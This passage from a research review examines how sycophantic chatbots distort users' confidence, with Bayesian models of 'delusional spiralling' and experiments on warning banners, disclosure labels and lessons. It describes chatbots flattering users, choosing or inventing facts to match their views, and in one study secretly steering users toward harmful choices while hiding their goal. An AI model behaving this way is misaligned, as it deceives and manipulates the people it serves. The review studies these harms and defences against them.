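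Participants' confidence in an answer was only slightly informative about whether it was right, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Most people's sensitivity was above 0.5, but the most common values were around 0.6. One reason may be that people who haven't worked through a problem have little basis for doubting the answer, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the problem and accepting the answer.

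The finding about AI literacy drew the most attention. At the end of the experiment, people rated their own technical understanding of AI, ability to appraise it critically and skill in using it. The table shows how these ratings correlated with three other measures.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Overestimating one's score | Average confidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
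| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Practical use | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

People who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident, but none of the three ratings was significantly related to sensitivity, and none was associated with a better score. Only technical understanding was significantly linked to overestimation, accounting for about 4% of the differences between people. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

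This correlation might only reflect how generously people rate themselves in general, since both the literacy score and the estimated test score are self-ratings. People also rated their literacy after the test, when those who believed they had done well may have felt they understood AI. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who claims to know how AI works can tell when it has misled them.

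AI does not always leave people with poor self-monitoring. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), average sensitivity on a final test was 0.70 for people who had used an AI assistant and 0.75 for people who had not, a difference that was not significant. But the test had only six questions, so each person's score is very rough.

### How agreement turns into confidence

Fernandes and colleagues did not make ChatGPT sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, examines what sycophancy adds and shows that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. The person only has to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the evidence, and need not be vain or want to be right.

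A rational person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true × old belief in it

A person who kept asking an honest chatbot questions would approach the truth, because its evidence would reflect the world as it is. A sycophantic chatbot gives the evidence one would expect to see if the user were right. The user doesn't know this and treats evidence from both chatbots the same way.

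Suppose 100 people ask about the same business plan, which is in fact bad. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. When asked for their view, 60 say "good" and 40 say "bad". A randomly chosen fact about a plan is encouraging 80% of the time if the plan is good and 20% if it is bad. An honest chatbot gives each person a random fact about the plan. A sycophantic one gives encouraging facts 80% of the time to people who said "good" and 20% to people who said "bad". The table shows the average belief that the plan is good.

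| | Before | After one honest fact | After one sycophantic fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 who said "good" | 60% | 39% | 74% |
| The 40 who said "bad" | 60% | 39% | 39% |
| Everyone | 60% | 39% | 60% |

The honest facts move the whole group toward the truth. The sycophantic ones leave the group's average unchanged but make each side surer of what it had already said. If the chatbot keeps choosing facts to fit those first statements, 60 people end up almost certain that a bad plan is good, and the other 40 end up almost certain of the truth only because they happened to start with it.

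Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief does not change for any set of hypotheses. The proof assumes that people state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, as the 60 and 40 do here. If all 100 people had named the option they thought more likely, all would have said "good", and the average would have risen to 74%. Sycophancy could then make a group overconfident as well as keep it from learning.

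### The rule-discovery experiment

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other sequences to find out what it was. People mostly proposed sequences that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted, and take that as confirmation, although the rule was "increasing numbers".

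In the new version, the chatbot chose the sequences, and the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They guessed and rated again after each of two more sequences from GPT-5.1.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. One chose sequences that fitted the person's guess, and another chose sequences that contradicted it. A third took its sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth had no special instructions for choosing them. The table shows how many people found the rule and how much confidence changed from the first guess to the last.

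| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about sequences. With it, 11.8% found the rule.

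The effect on confidence is the firmest result. People became more confident with the ordinary chatbot, even though 94% of them were wrong. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points when they didn't. Before the last rating, 16% of the random group dropped out, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but this difference could not produce a gap of 66 points.

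The evidence on discovery is more mixed. People found the rule far less often with the ordinary chatbot than with random sequences, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The difference they had predicted, between sequences that fit a person's guess and sequences that broke it, was not significant (p = 0.14). Making people doubt themselves is apparently not enough for them to find the rule. They also need evidence about what the rule is, and a sequence that an AI picks to break one guess may provide little of it.

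Batista and Griffiths suggest that the ordinary chatbot might have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would not be flattery in the usual sense. The result for the user is the same. Every sequence the chatbot was supposed to give obeyed the real rule, so a person who checked each one would have found no errors and still been misled, because sequences like 10-4-22 were missing.

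The game took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs that people care about. But in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots also made people more certain of their political opinions.

### Asking the chatbot when in doubt

Self-monitoring protects people by making them doubt themselves when they are wrong, so they stop and check. Sycophancy interferes with this because it raises their confidence without making their answer more likely to be right.

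Femi and Grace show how the interference could work. Suppose each asks a sycophantic chatbot about the 40 answers she is unsure of, and it agrees with all of them. Because Femi is good at sensing her mistakes, 30 of the answers she asks about are wrong, compared with 16 of Grace's. She therefore receives nearly twice as much false reassurance as Grace. If the agreement convinces them both, each becomes sure of all 100 of her answers, including the 40 that are wrong, and Femi's sensitivity drops from 0.79 to 0.5. Neither would then see any reason to listen to a reliable advisor.

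Agreement could do harm even if it left Femi's sensitivity unchanged. Suppose she is 80% confident when she feels sure and 30% when she doesn't, and she looks up any answer below 40%. If the chatbot's agreement adds 20 points to her confidence in every answer, her confidence still ranks her answers as well as before. But no answer now falls below 40%, so she looks nothing up.

No one has shown that good self-monitors suffer in this way. Femi might stay doubtful after the chatbot agrees, or might ask it to argue the other side. But there is direct evidence that wrong AI advice can suppress doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) designed questions that the AI would get wrong. People without AI often admitted that they didn't know the answer, but people with access to it almost never did, whether they had asked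 for the advice or it had appeared on the screen unasked. Those with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made people with AI admit ignorance more often, but still much less often than people without it. The study didn't test sycophancy, because the AI supplied answers rather than agreeing with people's own.

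### The experiment nobody seems to have done

To find out whether metacognitive skill protects people from sycophancy, researchers would have to measure people's sensitivity first and then see how far a sycophantic chatbot sways them. No published study appears to have done this. *Designing Against Deskilling* measured sensitivity as a possible effect of AI use, not as a possible predictor of how much AI influences people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) is about the AI's sensitivity, and shows that people make better decisions when an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who were more confident in their own planning followed an AI's advice less closely, but this finding concerns how confident they were, not whether their confidence was justified.

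A proper test would need many questions, since a handful gives only a rough score. *The future of metacognition research* explains that the usual measure of sensitivity also changes with how well people perform. Researchers would therefore need to adjust the difficulty until everyone got about the same share right, or they might mistake knowledge for self-monitoring. They would then test the interaction between sensitivity and sycophancy, which could easily take thousands of people.

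They should also include a task that has no answer key. A person can be good at sensing which logic problems they got wrong and still be unable to tell whether their essay is brilliant or whether they treated a friend fairly. People can also recognize that an answer may be wrong without knowing what made it seem right, which they judge poorly when they deny their own biases.

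## Warnings that a chatbot flatters, and a model of a forewarned user

People who can't tell when flattery is influencing them might still resist it if they were warned to expect it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* by putting warnings above a chat window. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life, such as excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. The conversation lasted eight turns, as in Cheng and colleagues' live chat.

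The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw no warning. The others saw a banner that stayed on the screen throughout:

- The AI banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner told people that the chatbot was an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The harm banner repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

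The AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The sycophancy banner lowered people's trust in the chatbot's ethics by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its competence by 0.11. People also found it less objective (by 0.11) and were less inclined to use it again (by 0.15). The harm banner had similar effects and also lowered people's ratings of the quality of the replies. But people felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot with either of these two banners.

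The banners had less clear effects on what people thought of their own behaviour. People who saw the sycophancy banner felt 0.08 standard deviations less in the right, or about a seventh of a point on a 1-to-7 scale, and were 0.06 standard deviations more willing to repair the relationship. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Which null results hold up

A non-significant result can mean that a warning does nothing useful, or that the study was too small to tell. Ibrahim and colleagues set a rule in advance to tell these apart. They treated 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest improvement worth caring about. They would conclude that the warning banner had no meaningful benefit if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below that threshold, and that it worked if the whole interval lay above zero. Any other result would be inconclusive.

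The table applies the rule to their intervals. A positive number is an improvement, meaning that people felt less in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

| Outcome and banner | Improvement | 95% interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right: AI | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Too close to call |
| Feeling in the right: sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
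| Feeling in the right: harm | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair: AI | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No meaningful benefit |
| Willingness to repair: sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to repair: harm | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | No meaningful benefit |

Only two of the six results clearly support the claim that the banners don't help, and neither concerns the plain sycophancy banner. The upper limit for the AI banner in the first row rounds to 0.15, so the exact value could be above or below the cutoff. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its data justify. The inconclusive results don't suggest that the banners worked, though, because with groups of about 650, even a useless banner would give an inconclusive result about a fifth of the time.

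The title's contrast between perceptions that shifted and influence that did not is also less certain than it looks. The sycophancy banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the 0.03 difference between them could easily be chance.

In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people with an agreeing chatbot felt more in the right than people with a critical one by about 0.6 standard deviations, and were less willing to repair the relationship by about 0.3. Relative to those differences, the sycophancy banner removed at most a third of the effect on feeling in the right, but possibly more than half of the effect on willingness to repair. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*), a warning about open persuasion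 roughly halved a chatbot's influence, and the banner study can't rule out a benefit that large for willingness to repair.

These shares are rough because everyone in the banner study talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so T is always 1 in the regression from the first section. Random assignment makes the comparison between banners fair, but the study didn't measure how much the flattery influenced anyone, so it can't show what fraction of that influence a banner removed. Cheng and colleagues' figures are a poor substitute because part of their gap came from the critical chatbot lowering people's opinion of their conduct. If flattery accounted for only half of the gap, a banner that removed 0.19 would have removed nearly two thirds of flattery's effect on feeling in the right.

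A second, non-sycophantic chatbot would also have shown how the warnings affect people's response to good advice. A person who reads that a chatbot may validate them when they are wrong might discount its support when they are right. Nobody in this study knew who was right, so becoming less sure of themselves did not necessarily make people more accurate.

People who saw either sycophancy warning said they were less likely to return to the chatbot, which was one of the clearer effects. If they did return less often, they would hear less flattery in total, even if each conversation swayed them as much as before. However, Ibrahim and colleagues measured only people's intention to return, after a single conversation.

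### A video of other people being flattered

A warning could be a line above a chat window or a video in which the chatbot validates other people. The video is a sensible idea because users often fail to see that a chatbot is biased in their favour. Rathje and colleagues call this failure "blindness to sycophantic AI", as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, and most of the students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues showed it too. A video of the chatbot agreeing with people on opposite sides would reveal a bias that is hard to see in a single conversation. Onlookers also tend to judge flattery more harshly than its targets do.

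But the third-person effect makes it easy to accept that other people fall for something. A viewer can conclude that the chatbot flatters anyone and still think it happened to be right in their own case. Sagarin and colleagues' "shown" lesson prevented this by making students catch their own mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning, like their banners, may not persuade people that the risk applies to them. They also suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners didn't address, or that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding the chatbot. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

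Warnings about flattery have had disappointing results in politics as well as in private quarrels. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

The banner study measured influence but not how resistant people thought they were. It therefore can't show whether a warning helps people more if they call themselves easy to flatter, or whether people who call themselves hard to flatter ignore it.

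### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly settled on a simpler message, that the user is dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know this. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to give notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is. The AI banner is close to what these rules require, but the other two describe how the chatbot behaves, which these duties do not cover.

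Another study strengthens the banner study's evidence that an AI label leaves a chatbot's influence unchanged. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among people who saw a prominent label modelled on the EU's design. The study ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, which is again 0.15 standard deviations.

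The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. Almost 30% of the people without a label mistakenly remembered seeing one. The chatbot in this experiment pushed its own position instead of adopting the user's, but it is hard to see why the same label would work better against flattery, since it doesn't indicate whose side the chatbot will take.

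A law that prevents people from mistaking a chatbot for a human may be worth having even if it doesn't make anyone harder to persuade, but it shouldn't count as protection against sycophancy.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Some people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Torres eventually suspected that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but his delusions continued to worsen.

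Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, and whether knowing about it would help. Batista and Griffiths had already shown that a sycophantic chatbot can make a rational person overconfident, but they assumed a user who doesn't suspect the sycophancy.

In one of the examples Chandra and colleagues use, a woman wonders whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. They are in fact safe. She starts out undecided, with a 50% belief in each possibility, and every round of the conversation then follows the same steps:

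1. She voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she will say so.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of being worrying if vaccines are dangerous, and a 40% chance if they are safe.
3. The chatbot gives her one fact. With probability π its reply is sycophantic, and it picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it is impartial and passes on one of the two real facts at random.
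4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user thinks every reply is impartial. She believes a worrying fact is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. One such fact raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 60%. A reassuring fact divides the odds by 1.5. Once she has seen twelve more worrying facts than reassuring ones, her estimate is above 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

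The spiral comes from a feedback loop in which each worrying fact makes her more likely to voice the worry in the next round, and a sycophantic reply then supplies another worrying fact. The chatbot has no plan to convince her of anything, and if she had happened to voice the opposite opinion early on, the same loop would probably have made her certain of the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic. With an impartial chatbot, the naive user almost never spiralled. A short calculation shows that her chance of doing so by bad luck is under 0.8%. The rate rose with π. It was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was.

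Invented facts explain only part of this. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level. A sycophantic chatbot that could use only true facts still caused some, because it could mislead the user by choosing which facts to share. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, this chatbot can offer a worrying fact if at least one of its two facts is worrying. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring, so the chatbot has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of having a worrying fact to offer. An impartial reply has only a 40% chance of being worrying.

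### What the forewarned user does differently

The forewarned user knows exactly how the chatbot works but not how sycophantic it is. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about the chatbot together:

new belief in (H, π) ∝ [πS + (1 − π)I] × old belief in (H, π)

H is one of the two possibilities, that vaccines are dangerous or that they are safe. S is the chance that a sycophantic reply would contain this kind of fact if H were true, and I is the same chance for an impartial reply.

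Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot answers with a worrying fact. A sycophantic chatbot would certainly do this, so S is 1 whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. I is 0.6 if they are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe. Her average guess for π is 0.5, so the chance of the reply is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous. If they are safe, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, while the naive user's would rise to 60%.

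She also becomes more suspicious of the chatbot, and her average guess for π rises from 0.50 to 0.56. As the chatbot keeps agreeing, the difference between her and the naive user becomes very large. The table shows how sure each user would be that vaccines are dangerous if she voiced that opinion every time and the chatbot always agreed.

| User | After 1 agreeing reply | After 12 agreeing replies |
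|---|---|---|
| Naive | 60% | 99% |
| Forewarned, chatbot may invent facts | 53% | 60% |
| Forewarned, chatbot uses only true facts | 58% | 97% |

If the chatbot may invent facts, no amount of agreement can make the forewarned user more than 60% confident, because she concludes that it would agree with anything and stops learning from it.

To spiral, the forewarned user needs some reason to trust the chatbot's agreement, and a few unlucky contradictions beforehand can provide one. Suppose she says vaccines are safe and the chatbot replies with a worrying fact. A sycophantic reply would never contradict her, so she doesn't discount the fact, and her average guess for π falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If she then voices the worry and the chatbot agrees, her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises to 65%, higher than endless agreement alone could have raised it.

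This fits a pattern in the simulations. When the chatbot could invent facts, forewarned users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot only if 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that, the rate fell because heavy sycophancy is easier to detect. A moderately sycophantic chatbot could therefore mislead someone who tests it by checking whether it ever disagrees.

Flattery is harder to detect when a chatbot can state only true facts. The forewarned user can't dismiss a worrying fact as an invention, and the chatbot sometimes has to contradict her because it has no true fact that agrees with her. Twelve agreeing replies in a row would be rare, but would leave her 97% sure. In the simulations, forewarned users were more vulnerable to this chatbot than to one that could make facts up. Preventing a sycophantic chatbot from inventing facts, without making it less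 sycophantic, would help naive users but might slightly increase the risk to forewarned ones.

### How far awareness helps

Chandra and colleagues stress that forewarned users remain vulnerable in their simulations, but the model also implies that awareness helps a great deal. If a perfectly rational person has an accurate picture of her source, she is right at least 99% of the time when she first becomes 99% sure of something. So, averaged over all levels of sycophancy, forewarned users become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, however long they talk. For naive users, the rate climbs to 50%.

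Chandra and colleagues compare the remaining risk to a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Knowing the strategy keeps the judge's beliefs accurate on average but can't prevent every wrong verdict. The researchers add that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

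The model predicts that warnings help much more than the experiments suggest. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the chatbot always took the user's side. In the model, a forewarned user would hardly have changed their view in response, but real people who saw a banner warning of sycophancy trusted the chatbot a little less than people who didn't and were about as convinced that they were in the right.

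The most obvious reason is that a banner leaves people less prepared than the forewarned user in the model. That user knows all the chatbot's strategies, starts out unsure how often it uses each, and updates her beliefs after every reply. Someone who has read a one-sentence warning knows only that the chatbot "may" agree when they are wrong, and has no idea how often it does.

Another possibility is that people discount the chatbot's word but not its reasons. The user in the model can't check a headline, so she has to rely on how much she trusts the source. But someone discussing a family quarrel may hear an argument such as "you had already asked your sister twice", and can judge whether it is true and whether it matters. This would explain why trust could fall without opinions changing much. It need not be irrational, because an argument can be sound even if a flatterer makes it. However,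 the chatbot leaves out the arguments on the sister's side, and the user would have to think of them unaided to correct for the omission. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, too, the one-sided choice of facts was mainly what hardened people's attitudes.

### Testing the other assumptions

The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, never from a doctor, a friend or a headline she sees on her own. If a conversation lasted long enough for her to find outside evidence, that evidence would pull her toward the truth, so the simulated rates of spiralling are not forecasts. Chandra and colleagues chose parameters they considered plausible, and claim only that the pattern between conditions holds under other choices. They cite a study that put the sycophancy of several leading models at 50 to 70%, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

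Real chatbots also give far more than one fact at a time, and much of it is useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that talking to an AI brought people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate where there was a right answer. With a more sycophantic version of the AI, choices still moved closer together, but by less. This is evidence against reading the spiral as a description of ordinary chatbot use, because a naive user in the model becomes more extreme. The same paper allows that sycophancy could outweigh this convergence in matters closer to people's identity or ego, and the results on quarrels and politics suggest that it sometimes does.

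Chandra and colleagues go too far in describing their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how robust real people can be. A stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot produces will never spiral, and is in this sense more robust than any rational user, but also learns nothing from a reliable chatbot. The model does show that good reasoning alone doesn't guarantee safety, so a misled user has not necessarily been careless.

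The real cases don't show how much suspicion helps either. Torres kept spiralling after he became suspicious, and so did Allan Brooks, who had come to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. But reporters look for people who came to harm, and someone who grew suspicious in the first week and stopped using the chatbot would not have made the news. Suspicion could still protect most people despite these two cases.

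The model assumes that the forewarned user applies the warning to her own conversation, but people who think flattery doesn't work on them may not. A user might accept that chatbots flatter other people but believe that this one agrees with her because she is right. She has then set π to zero for herself, so her beliefs will move exactly as the naive user's do. Twelve agreeing replies will take her to 99%, even if she understands sycophancy well. The model can't be used to estimate how many people reason like this. To find out, researchers could ask users before a conversation how often a chatbot would wrongly agree with them and how often with others, and then test whether a warning does less for those who report a larger gap.

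## Warnings and lessons that did reduce AI persuasion

Warnings have worked better when a chatbot argues for a position of its own than when it takes the user's side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale. Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's side. The warning cut this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37–60%).

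In raw points, though, the cut was only 2.1 (0.7 to 3.4), a quarter of 8.4 rather than half. Both figures can be right because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each topic or style of argument and then averaged the percentages, and attitudes moved much further in some cases than in others.

The percentage may understate the warning's benefit. The chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answers, so some of the movement was probably the usual drift of extreme answers toward the middle. Suppose unwarned people moved 8 points and warned people moved 4, but everyone would have drifted 2 points anyway. The warning then cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, by two thirds rather than half. The drift doesn't distort the gap in points between the two groups, because the warning was assigned at random.

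Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. That fuller warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, so the extra detail seems to have added little.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a long disclosure reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness, but a label identifying it as an AI did not. For the long disclosure, a third of the 1,500 participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a card saying that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The card named the policy the chatbot would promote and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal.

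These people's attitudes moved 6.3 points toward the policy, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw no disclosure. They also looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the others. They stayed interested in the conversation and wrote slightly more messages.

About 79% of the people shown the disclosure remembered it. If it helped only those people, it cut their movement by about 8.6 points. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered, but Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that it wasn't mainly the part giving the chatbot's side of the argument.

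### Describing the chatbot as a political opponent

A warning can also reduce persuasion when the chatbot is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that rent limits improve the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then talked with each of the 2,144 participants about one of the beliefs they held, with instructions to change their mind without making up evidence.

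Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from text slanted toward the party they opposed, so Republicans were told it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. A stronger version of the warning added political donations or remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger version, so the stronger version reduced the drop by 28% (16 to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief completely from 34% to 22%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive.

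Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, but not in which direction. This warning had almost no effect. Orchinik and Rand didn't specify a direction in their general warning either, but they did tell people that a model might have motives beyond giving accurate information. Perhaps people discount a source more readily when they suspect an ulterior motive than when they only expect mistakes, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

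DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked people how much they knew about the topic. They found no sign that the party message's effect depended on how much people said they knew. This is weak evidence, because their study would have detected such an interaction only about one time in six under Gelman's default guess about their size. The finding also concerns who responds to a warning, not who resists a chatbot without one.

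### Warnings during the conversation

Warnings attached to particular replies reduced persuasion the most. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The chatbot secretly steered them toward something harmful, such as high-risk decisions, using tactics that included flattery.

After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained how it might work on the reader. People without these warnings moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

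Because this points out manipulation in the user's own conversation, it is closer to the "shown" lesson on misleading advertisements than a general banner is.

But no company could simply copy the system. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, so the system could show warnings without having to detect tactics in the text. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the replies alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

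Even with the warnings, people did not resist in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Those who resisted less moved further toward the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), although being persuaded could also have made them resist less.

### Playing the part of a model

A lesson given in advance might protect people without any need for detection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose between answers to earn a reward. They also see how a model can produce stereotypes, emotional appeals and personalised persuasion.

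The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to take the tutorial or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels and promoted some of them as "featured". Nobody paid real money, but the researchers asked people to behave as if they were spending their own.

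The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). If a chatbot would otherwise persuade 50% of people, the tutorial would reduce that to about 37%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true figure could be as low as 25% or almost as high as 50%.

People who took the tutorial also rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. But people's ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict whether the chatbot persuaded them (β = −0.04, p = 0.72, where β is roughly the change in persuasion, in standard deviations, for a rating one standard deviation higher).

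The two results are compatible, because a lesson can raise both self-ratings and resistance on average even if the ratings don't predict who resists. If that happened here, asking people whether they feel more AI-literate is a poor way to find out whether a lesson has protected them.

The study is too small to settle this. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.11, so the true β could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.18. Jones and colleagues found a weak link between people's descriptions of their habits and persuasion, which would be roughly 0.1 in size on this scale, well within that range. Only two of the ten literacy items were about AI persuasion. Everyone also used a persuasive chatbot, so the ratings may partly reflect who would have donated or picked a featured hotel anyway.

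Participants rated their AI expertise and their experience with persuasion before the lesson. Those who rated their AI expertise higher were not significantly harder to persuade. Those who reported more experience with persuasion gave in more often (odds ratio 1.22 for each point on the scale), for reasons that are unclear from the study.

### Two lessons that failed

Reading a longer text about ChatGPT did not reduce students' over-reliance on its wrong answers in a study by Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The 36 students, in their last year of school in Estonia, read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. They then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong.

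| | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 55.9% | 80.9% | 25.0 points |
| Longer lesson | 48.7% | 63.2% | 14.5 points |

Students who had the longer lesson accepted significantly fewer right answers, but not significantly fewer wrong ones. They were therefore, if anything, worse at telling the two apart, even though they felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

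This study is weak evidence that the lesson failed, because it had only 36 students. The lesson reduced acceptance of wrong answers by an estimated 0.25 standard deviations, as large an effect as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure had, but a study this small can't distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested a lesson about sycophancy. Their 60 participants ranked items by how useful they would be in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the other got general advice on writing clear prompts.

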